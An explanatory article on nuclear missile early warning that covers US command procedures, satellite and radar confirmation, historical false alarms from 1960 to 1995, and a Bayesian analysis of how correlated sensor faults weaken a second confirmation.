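# Checking nuclear early-warning alarms with AI, and what happens when confirmation is missing or destroyed

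## How a missile warning reaches a launch decision

Missile early warning is the detection and reporting of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first early-warning systems during the Cold War, when long-range bombers and then rockets made it possible to strike a country's weapons and government with little notice. Early warning is the first part of a larger system that American officials call nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, centres, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give or withhold launch orders. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American version consists of 204 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

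NC3 has two competing duties. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, it must never allow nuclear use that the president has not specifically authorised (negative control), and it must always allow use that the president has authorised (positive control). Warning affects both, because a president who is not told of an attack cannot order a response, while a false alarm may lead the president to order one when no attack is happening.

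### Satellites, radars and flight times

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, then coasts to its target. Its exhaust is very bright in the infrared, so an infrared satellite in a high orbit can detect it soon after launch, usually once the missile has climbed above any cloud. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the US Space Force units that run the sensors, lists two generations of these satellites, the older Defense Support Program and the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Most of them are in geostationary orbit, with a constant view of a large part of the globe. Other SBIRS sensors follow elongated orbits and cover narrower regions for part of the time. According to the directive, the main satellite squadron's purpose is to detect missiles during powered flight. From the plume, analysts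 can work out where and when the missile was launched, its probable type and roughly where it is heading. The plume disappears when the engines stop, and these satellites then largely lose track of the missile.

Radar detects the object itself by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, so it can follow a cold warhead long after burnout and measure its path well enough to predict where it will land. The curve of the Earth limits its range. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in the air, a radar can reach an object at height *h* out to a ground distance of *R* arccos(*R*/(*R*+*h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. This distance is about 1,900 km for an object 300 km up and about 3,800 km for one 1,300 km up. A missile rising from the Russian interior is therefore below the horizon of every American radar while its engines burn. The radars in Greenland and Alaska can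 detect it some minutes after the first satellite report, and those in the continental United States later still.

A missile's flight time depends mainly on distance. Russian missile fields are roughly 10,000 km from the central United States. On the path that needs the least energy, a missile covering that distance would be moving at about 7.2 km per second at engine cut-off, reach a peak height of about 1,300 km and land after about 32 minutes. For a missile fired from a submarine 3,000 km away, the figures are 4.9 km per second, about 650 km and 15 minutes. These calculations ignore air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the powered climb, but the flight times are close to the official ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) puts the flight from Russian territory at around 30 minutes and a launch from a submarine near the American coast at perhaps half that.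 A submarine can come closer than 3,000 km, and a missile can fly a flatter path, which may save time and also keeps it under the radar horizon for longer.

The American radars look mainly north and out over the oceans. They are at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik (formerly Thule) in Greenland, Fylingdales in England, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California and Cavalier in North Dakota, with others in supporting roles. According to Space Operations Command, seven ground radars together cover the polar approaches completely. Coverage to the south is thinner. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction.

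Satellites give an early report, and radars give a later, more exact one. According to Space Operations Command's directive, satellite output alone cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning. The United States therefore looks for agreement between satellites and radars, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Other sensors, mainly on GPS satellites, detect nuclear explosions. They can remove much of the doubt about an attack, but only after a warhead has gone off.

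Few of the nine nuclear-armed states have all of this equipment. The United States and Russia operate both warning satellites and long-range warning radars. China has large radars and a newer, less well documented group of infrared satellites. Britain has the Fylingdales radar on its soil and gets satellite warning from the United States. France has flown small demonstration satellites but has no established warning constellation and relies on allied data. Israel has its own missile-defence radars, hosts an American one and receives American satellite warning. India has long-range tracking radars but no publicly known satellite dedicated to missile warning. Pakistan and North Korea have no publicly known warning satellites or long-range warning radar networks. Most of the information on countries other than the United States comes from foreign governments and independent analysts, so parts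 of this list are uncertain. Distance matters as much as equipment, because missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes and even a good sensor could add little time.

### From the operator's console to the president

The most detailed public account of American procedure is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. In November 2018 the command released a redacted copy of the 111-page document to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays of *On the Precipice*), published a close reading in July 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026). He cautions that a later instruction may have superseded this one and that much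 of the equipment may have changed. The organisation has changed, since the 2022 directive sends sensor reports to the missile warning centres of US Space Command, which did not exist as a separate command in 2011. But the standard seems to have stayed the same, because the directive requires the same qualities (timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous) in almost the same words as the older instruction.

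SI 534-16 divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from a background that includes aurora, solar glare, radio interference and known satellites. Discrimination means analysing events to identify those whose location and heading threaten American interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or voice, with enough detail to establish who, what, when and where.

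According to the instruction, all three produce some anomalous reports, at a rate operators can adjust but never bring to zero. The same is true of any detector with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from glare but makes the system miss some fainter launches, and lowering it does the reverse. Someone therefore has to decide how to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

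Discrimination matters more than a newcomer might expect, because most of what the satellites report as missiles really are missiles. The crew usually has to work out what was launched and where it is heading, rather than whether there was a launch at all. Hayes cites six to 20 launches in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the main satellite crews work, and notes that combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. Under the instruction, a missile is a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, security interests or allies. Scheduled launches from the United States and Canada have their own category.

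Suppose a satellite detects several plumes over Russia. The data go to the Mission Control Station at Buckley, where the crew analyse the event, identify its type and release a report. The report travels by two routes at once, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that should survive a nuclear attack. Software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate so that the crew there don't count the same missile twice.

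The report goes next to the missile warning centre and the command centre of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Staff there compare the satellite report with whatever the radars have picked up, work out the character of any attack and advise NORAD's commander, who judges whether North America is under attack. Other commands assess attacks in their own regions. Under the 2011 instruction, the head of Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make it.

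A suspicious event sets off a series of conference calls. In the sequence that Hays describes, the early calls assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details and coordinate a response. A final conference oversees the sending of orders. Each call follows a script, and the participants can include the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Most events never reach the later conferences. Hayes reprints a table from Barbara Marsh's 1985 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which only six events led to a threat assessment conference, although officers had held many routine conferences.

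If the warning reaches the president, the military aide who stays close by opens a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment, and advisers go through the options. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an analysis on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, Lewis stresses that the president alone decides and that no one can recall the order once it has gone out, even if the alarm turns out to be false. To give the order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card. The National Military Command Center then turns the decision into a short encrypted message to the submarines, bombers and missile crews.

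Only the outer limits of the time this takes are well documented. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, and it repeats the estimate in its *Defense Primer* (2024). Bruce Blair, a Princeton specialist and former missile launch officer, put the maximum at ten minutes in The Japan Times (2017). These are outsiders' estimates, and no official rule guarantees a president a minimum amount of time.

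The time allowed to the sensor operator, to NORAD and to each conference is harder to establish. SI 534-16 mentions ten measures of warning performance, at least for the regional system, but they are blacked out in the released copy. Hayes takes them to include the delay between a sensor receiving data and the report arriving, and the time needed to get confirmation from a second type of sensor. Subtraction still gives a rough total for the steps other than the president's decision. If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes and the president has ten, 20 remain for detection, the first radar track, the conferences, the order and the launch of missiles from their silos. A 15-minute flight leaves five. Some of those steps cannot be shortened much, so an attack from a nearby submarine would probably also cut into the president's ten minutes.

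### Strategic and theatre warning

The chain above deals with strategic warning, which is warning of an attack on North America. The same satellites also provide theatre warning to American and allied troops abroad, who face shorter-range missiles and have much less time to take cover. Strategic Command runs the two services to opposite standards. For strategic warning, SI 534-16 allows "little room for error" and calls for unambiguous reports. For theatre warning, regional commanders have adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of unambiguous reporting and openly accepts more false reports.

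Both choices are sensible given the consequences of a mistake. A unit that takes shelter needlessly loses some sleep, but its members can die if the alarm comes late. At the strategic level, a false report could contribute to a nuclear war.

In peacetime, a theatre crew must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile message goes out. Hayes points out that this is not a two-person rule, because one operator can do both. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. The safeguard against an inadvertent report therefore becomes optional when a wrong report could do the most harm. This is a consistent choice within the theatre system, because missiles are also more likely to be real then. A short voice report follows, giving the caller's identity, whether there is one launch or several, the nearest country of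 origin and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. The missile warning centre then sorts true data from false and gives users a summary that includes a worst case.

The theatre and strategic services are formally separate, and theatre data travel over their own communications network. But the two share satellites and the control station at Buckley, and one Space Force unit, Delta 4, is in charge of both, according to another directive from Space Operations Command. SI 534-16 lists errors that crews should expect, including misclassifying a theatre missile as an event of another warning category, or the reverse. It notes that correct classification matters because it prompts actions at the strategic level.

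Hayes concludes from this that a central system could now pass a regional error upwards within seconds or minutes, and amplify it. In the 1980s, he argues, regional commands were loosely connected, so a mistake in one was likely to die out before it reached the centre. The shared equipment and the mistyping entry show that such a path exists, but not how often an error has travelled along it, and Hayes offers no case of one that did. An error would also have to get past NORAD's separate assessment and the conferences. Hayes's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the instruction repeatedly insists that warning must be "unambiguous" while conceding that anomalous reports will never stop. Staff can resolve some ambiguity before a report goes up the chain, but where they cannot, a rule that demands clear reports may only hide the doubt from the people above them.

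### Launch under attack and riding out an attack

How much the minutes matter depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning. It can launch under attack, which means firing after the warning but before the incoming warheads land, or ride out the attack, which means waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding on retaliation.

Writers use the first term differently. Lewis uses it as defined here, for the option to fire American land-based missiles once Russian missiles are on their way. Hays calls that option "launch on tactical warning" and reserves "launch under attack" for a launch after the first explosions. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, has separate entries for launch on warning and launch under attack in its list of abbreviations. The definitions above depend on whether the order goes out before or after physical proof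 of an attack, because that is the distinction that matters for a false alarm.

There is pressure to fire early because an attack could destroy both the missiles and the system that commands them. An opponent knows where the fixed silos are, so missiles left in them may be lost. The Congressional Research Service considers the command system an even more important concern, since surviving weapons are of little use if the president cannot send them orders. Under a policy of launching under attack, the order must get through and the missiles must leave before the warheads arrive. Every minute officers spend checking the alarm leaves a minute less for deciding, and confirmation that arrives after that deadline cannot inform the decision.

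Riding out an attack removes the deadline for deciding on retaliation. The government can wait until explosions, or their absence, show whether the attack was real. It still needs fast warning to move its leaders and get aircraft off the ground. It also needs weapons that can survive the attack, which for the United States means chiefly submarines at sea, and commanders and communications that can survive as well. Supporters of early launch doubt that the commanders and communications would survive. Their critics reply that a submarine force already guarantees retaliation, and that saving the silo missiles is not worth the risk of starting a war by mistake.

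The United States has not publicly committed itself to either launching early or waiting. Lewis says the whole system favours speed because of the policy of launch under attack. Hays finds that American plans contain elements of both early launch and waiting, and that Washington deliberately keeps the balance unclear so that no attacker can count on catching the missiles in their silos. The two accounts are compatible, since a president can hold the option of early launch without meaning to use it. But to keep that option, sensors, staffs and conferences must all be able to deliver an answer in time for a launch under attack, whatever the president then decides.

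Bombers can take off on a missile warning and turn back if it proves false, but an intercontinental missile cannot be recalled or disabled in flight. A decision to launch under attack can therefore rest only on the evidence officers have gathered before the launch.

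## What counts as confirming an alarm

The main American test of a missile warning is dual phenomenology, which means checking whether satellite and radar data agree. The term has a fairly exact meaning, but people often use it loosely for any second check.

### Two physical effects, one event

Senators Hart and Goldwater gave the clearest official explanation in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report they wrote after a run of false alarms. They stress that the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical phenomena, and call this a fundamental design feature of the warning system and a cross-check for ambiguous data.

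Strategic Command's SI 534-16 uses the term more narrowly, to describe coverage. In the passages Hayes quotes, "warning coverage" means the system's ability to provide dual-phenomenology detection of long-range and submarine-launched missiles. It depends on the ratings of the infrared and radar systems. The sensors that detect nuclear explosions are also rated, but their rating does not count towards warning coverage. A system is green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent.

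Even when both ratings are green, half the area could be watched by only one kind of sensor. If the infrared sensors cover 75 per cent of the area and the radars also cover 75 per cent, the part that both cover could be as small as 50 per cent (75 + 75 − 100). Hayes does not say how Strategic Command combines the two ratings.

Together, these documents suggest a working definition. An alarm has dual-phenomenology confirmation when two sensors that respond to different physical effects have both detected the same event, and officers can still tell which sensor reported what. The effects must differ because glare that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor returns no radar echo. The event must be the same because two sensors can seem to agree when they have detected unrelated things. The reports must stay separate so that officers can notice when the sensors disagree.

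It is less clear whether confirmation is compulsory. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese early warning for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom (2026) write that the United States requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates. The official documents support only the weaker claim that the system has sensors able to check each other and that officers expect them to do so. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor the passages in Hayes mention a rule against launching on a warning from one sensor. Since the president alone decides whether to launch, such a rule would in practice restrain only his advisers.

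The practice is also specific to ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signals than large rockets, so satellites have trouble providing one of the two detections.

### Other kinds of second check

Redundancy means having a spare of the same equipment. Under SI 534-16, for example, two satellite ground sites may run in parallel, one as prime and the other as backup. A spare makes it less likely that a breakdown will cause a missed attack, but it does little to catch an error that both units would make. Two radars with the same design and software can misread the same object in the same way.

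A useful variant is to send one sensor's data by two routes. In 1980 the warning satellites and the coastal radars known as Pave Paws sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own processed version. Duty officers could learn much more from a mismatch, which meant that one version had to be wrong, than from a match, which meant only that nothing had corrupted the data on the way.

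In stereo coverage, two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. One satellite measures only the plume's direction, but combining the directions from two satellites gives its position in three dimensions. According to Hayes, SI 534-16 rates the older satellites green for an area of interest only if they have complete stereo coverage of it. Stereo coverage can catch some false alarms, such as reflected sunlight visible from only one angle. But both satellites detect heat, so a large fire or explosion would register on both.

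Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into a single track or verdict. According to Richter and Tom, it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and can speed up detection. But it can also hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose each sensor gives an event a score from 0 to 10. A dual-phenomenology rule might require at least 5 from the infrared satellite and at least 5 from the radar, while a crude fusion rule might require a total of 10. An event that scores 10 in the infrared and 0 on radar fails the first rule and passes the second. A well-designed fusion system would count the missing radar detection as evidence against an attack, but an officer who receives only the final verdict cannot tell how the system reached it.

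Richter and Tom think that China, which has both kinds of sensor, probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard, partly because Chinese military researchers have published so much on fused detection. They concede that outsiders can't be confident about this. Journal articles reveal much more about what engineers are working on than about what the officers on duty must do. Richter and Tom would change their minds if they found that China used fused results only as advice, or kept a separate assessment for each type of sensor. A country could therefore have both fusion and dual phenomenology if it kept the separate readings.

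The two-person rule requires two people to act before a step can go ahead, which protects against one person's mistake or malice. But if both are looking at the same false display, they can both be wrong even when they follow the rule.

### Thule and the moon, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway.

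The usual explanation is that the radar calculated distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. An echo from an object 4,800 km away returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. The computer matched the moon's echoes to these more recent pulses and so placed the moon a few thousand kilometres away.

Officers had no infrared satellite to check, because the United States had not yet put a warning constellation into service. In the best-known version of the story, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was in New York for a meeting of the United Nations, which made a Soviet attack on the United States that day seem unlikely. Officers later traced the echoes to the moon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*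 (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that NORAD quickly understood the warning to be false, but the number of minutes is poorly documented. (Thule caused another scare in 1961, when headquarters lost contact with it.)

Dual phenomenology is well suited to catching this kind of error. The moon was a real object, and a second radar of the same design with the moon in view might have produced the same error. An infrared satellite watching the Soviet Union would have detected no missile launches.

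### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Accounts differ on how the false data got there. Newspapers reported at the time that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same explanation. The National Security Archive calls the newspaper story a distortion. It says NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that no one could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still wasn't sure whether to blame a person, the computer or both. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says only that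 test data inadvertently entered the live computers, which fits either account.

Staff checked the screens against the sensors. In one account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the radar sites reported seeing no attack. In another of its accounts, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. Both accounts may be accurate, but a sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence against one only if the sensor has had time to detect it. The northern radars pick up long-range missiles later than the satellites do, so the satellite result would have carried more weight at that point.

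The timing is also uncertain. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the outset. But according to a National Security Archive headline for a later release of documents, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. In the other accounts, NORAD ruled out an attack at about that time, so the headline may have omitted the word "no".

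The forces had already begun to react, whatever the staff believed. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on their highest alert, while Gulf News, citing The New York Times, describes a low-level alert. Afterwards NORAD got a separate test centre, which GAO says cost $16 million. NORAD officers told Hart that they had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm, but that the request had failed for lack of money.

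### The failed chip, June 1980

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the most detailed account of the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 intercontinental missiles that had apparently all landed already.

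SAC first telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch. NORAD's screen received its information by another route and never showed the false data. Officers then looked at the sensor readings. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts decided the warning was false, only the first of which depended on the sensors. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

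The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. But the formal alarm lasted until the threat assessment conference ended, 32 minutes after the first false display. The duty officer in the Pentagon had called this conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling it also triggered a standard response in the Pacific, where an airborne command post prepared for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

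Three days later, the false data came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. A software change meant to catch the error did not work in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alarm probably led only to a missile display conference, which is more junior than a threat assessment conference. GAO lists it as another threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater leave it off their list, and Brown's memorandum, written within days of the event, mentions only the missile display conference.

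Sources disagree about the date of the most famous incident in these alarms, a call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, writes in his memoir that the call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip would produce, but Gates blames exercise tapes, which belong to the November alarm, so he may have merged the two events.

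Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO testified that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements may be compatible, because the senators were considering a nuclear launch, while GAO's phrase could also cover bombers taking off.

In both the 1979 and 1980 alarms, the sensors were working and the error entered later in the warning system. Direct readings from any one sensor that should have detected the attack would have been enough to expose the error, without evidence of a second physical effect, as long as those readings reached officers without passing through the faulty equipment. SAC therefore changed its procedure so that, in most conditions, its duty officer had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers.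 Previously, the officer had alerted them at any sign of an attack.

Hart and Goldwater also raised a problem that this change did not solve. Staff at the command posts remained somewhat confused even after deciding that the data were false, and the senators wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion.

### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

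On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received the alerts at the Oko warning centre near Moscow (UPI, 2019). Accounts usually give the number as five, one missile followed by four more. The accepted explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds lined up with a satellite's view of the American missile fields and looked like rocket plumes.

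Petrov's job was to report what the system had detected, and he had no authority to launch anything. He later told interviewers that he had checked with the staff who monitored the satellite's optical picture, and that they had seen no missile. The Soviet warning radars did not confirm the launches either.

The radar result probably gave Petrov little evidence when he had to decide. On a least-energy path, a missile from Montana would have risen above the horizon of the Soviet radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, about ten minutes after launch. Petrov is usually said to have reported the alarm as false within about five minutes. If that is right, the radar could not yet have confirmed or refuted the alarm when he made his report.

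He therefore had to rely on other reasons. He said he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives some support to that distrust, though only indirectly. Podvig judged that Russia's combined system of radars and satellites could detect a massive attack but not reliably detect individual launches. However, Podvig was describing the system nearly two decades later, and missing a real launch is a different fault from reporting one that never happened.

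The alarm was shown to be false when the radars detected nothing and no warheads arrived. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that it took him 23 minutes to be sure. Dual phenomenology would have led to the right answer here too, but only after he felt he had to report.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The radar at Olenegorsk detected it. Because the rocket had several stages and climbed steeply to about 1,450 km, it could have resembled a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. One fear was that a single warhead exploding high above Russia might blind the radars before a larger attack.

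Russian officers followed the rocket's path and watched for further launches. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts still disagree about how seriously he and his generals took it.

Tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. According to most accounts, the officers concluded this within minutes, well before the rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

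Russia's warning satellites at the time mainly watched the American missile fields, so the radar was probably the only sensor that detected the rocket. If an infrared satellite had been watching Andøya, it would have detected the burning rocket motor and confirmed the radar's report. Two sensors relying on different physical effects would then have correctly detected the same launch, even though it was not an attack.

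### Three levels of confirmation

The Norwegian case shows that "confirmed" can mean at least three things. Officers may have confirmed that an object exists, that it is a missile aimed at their country, or that the country is under attack. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs further evidence.

American officers faced all of these problems within a few months. Between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's figures, they held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference. Two were data faults, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, in which there was no object, and the other two involved real objects.

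On 3 October 1979 the warning radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a real object, an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, but registered it as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four real submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training. For one of them, the system calculated a worrying "threat fan", the range of places where it might come down. The fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memorandum to Brzezinski from his military assistant.

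| Alarm | Was there an object? | Was it a missile aimed at the country? | Was it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Yes, the moon | No | No |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Yes, a spent rocket body | No | No |
| NORAD, November 1979 | No | No | No |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Yes, four missiles | No, but one projected path allowed for it | No |
| NORAD, June 1980 | No | No | No |
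| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | No, probably sunlight on clouds | No | No |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Yes, a research rocket | No | No |

Satellites and radars work well for the first level and, given time, for much of the second. While a rocket's motor burns, no one can know exactly when it will stop, so the satellite data leave a large possible landing area, which radar tracking can later narrow. A second sensor is therefore sometimes most useful for measuring the rocket's path, even when everyone already accepts that there was a launch.

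Neither sensor can establish the third level by itself. A missile heading for a country because of an accident, an unauthorised launch or a failed test would have the same track as one fired in a deliberate attack. The track also doesn't show whether the warhead is nuclear. Officers have to draw on other evidence, such as the number of missiles, the political situation and any advance notice of a test. Slemon used this kind of evidence when he asked about Khrushchev, as did Petrov when he pointed to the five missiles. Norway's letter would have been better evidence than either if it had reached Olenegorsk.

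A real launch can seem to confirm a false alarm. The National Security Archive cites Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Officers who checked their screens against the satellites would then have found real plumes over the Soviet Union. To avoid being misled, they would have had to notice that the number, place and time of those launches did not match the attack on the screens.

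## How much a second source should change the estimate

When a radar confirms a satellite alarm, an attack becomes more likely. How much more depends on how likely the attack was beforehand, and on how often the sensors would give the same readings with no attack under way. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

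odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability of an attack is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/5, or 80 per cent.

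### One alarm, then two

This section's example uses made-up numbers because the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the odds of a missile attack in any ten-minute period in peacetime (the prior odds) are 1 in 10 million, or about 0.5 per cent per year. A satellite system and a radar network each raise an alarm in 99 per cent of attacks. Each also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 ten-minute periods without an attack, or about five times a year.

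The likelihood ratio of a satellite alarm is then 0.99 divided by 0.0001, which is 9,900. Multiplying the prior odds by 9,900 gives odds of 0.00099, so the probability of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. The alarm makes an attack nearly 10,000 times more likely, but the alarm is still almost certainly false. Over ten million ten-minute periods (about 190 years), the satellites would report roughly one real attack and 1,000 false ones.

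If the radar also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 9,900, to 9.8 to 1. That is a probability of about 91 per cent. With these numbers, an attack becomes likely only after the second alarm, and about one such double alarm in 11 would still be false.

Here, the two sensors are independent if a false alarm from the satellites does not make a false alarm from the radar more likely. Their alarms will still often occur together, because a real attack sets off both.

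### When both sensors share a fault

Suppose a shared fault makes the radar network raise a false alarm after about 5 per cent of the satellites' false alarms, instead of 0.01 per cent. The fault could be in software that handles both sets of data, or in an algorithm that checks both. The likelihood ratio of the radar alarm then drops from 9,900 to about 20, and the probability of an attack after both alarms drops from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent.

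Tests of the radar alone would hardly reveal the shared fault, because it adds only about 5 per cent to the radar's false alarms. But with the fault, both sensors would raise a false alarm in the same ten-minute period about once in four years, compared with about once in 1,900 years if their errors were independent.

If the second sensor repeats a fraction *c* of the first sensor's false alarms, its agreement can multiply the odds of an attack by no more than 1/*c*. With *c* at 5 per cent, the probability of an attack would still be about 2 per cent even if the radar never made an independent mistake. Adding another sensor with the same fault would not help either, because it would also be wrong in almost every case where the satellites and radar were wrong together. For two alarms to make an attack more likely than not in this example, the radar must repeat fewer than about one in 1,000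 of the satellites' false alarms.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats sources that share errors as a single source with several possible levels of reliability. Whenever a source reports, the model updates the estimate of that source's reliability and reweights its earlier reports. This approach avoids counting one error as two pieces of evidence, but someone still has to know which sources share errors.

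### Three kinds of silence

Sometimes the satellites raise an alarm and the radar does not confirm it. Whether that is reassuring depends on why the radar is silent.

If the radar is working and detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall about a hundredfold. A working radar would miss only 1 per cent of attacks and would almost always detect nothing if there were no attack, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.01. The probability of an attack falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. This applies only once any missiles would have come into the radar's view. Earlier, when missiles would have risen above the horizon in only half of all possible attacks, detecting nothing would roughly halve the odds.

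If the radar is out of service for a reason unrelated to an attack, such as maintenance, the outage is equally likely whether or not an attack is under way. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 0.1 per cent. An officer who hears only "no radar confirmation" can't tell this case from the previous one, although the odds differ by a factor of 100.

An outage can also be evidence of a nuclear attack. Suppose an attacker would knock out the radar half the time, while the radar would fail by chance at that moment only one time in 1,000. The outage then has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the probability of a nuclear attack from 0.1 per cent to about 33 per cent. This result depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure. In a conventional war, an opponent might destroy the radar without intending to launch a nuclear attack. If the radar had a one-in-ten chance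 of being out of action when no nuclear attack was under way, the likelihood ratio would be 5 and the probability would rise to only about 0.5 per cent.

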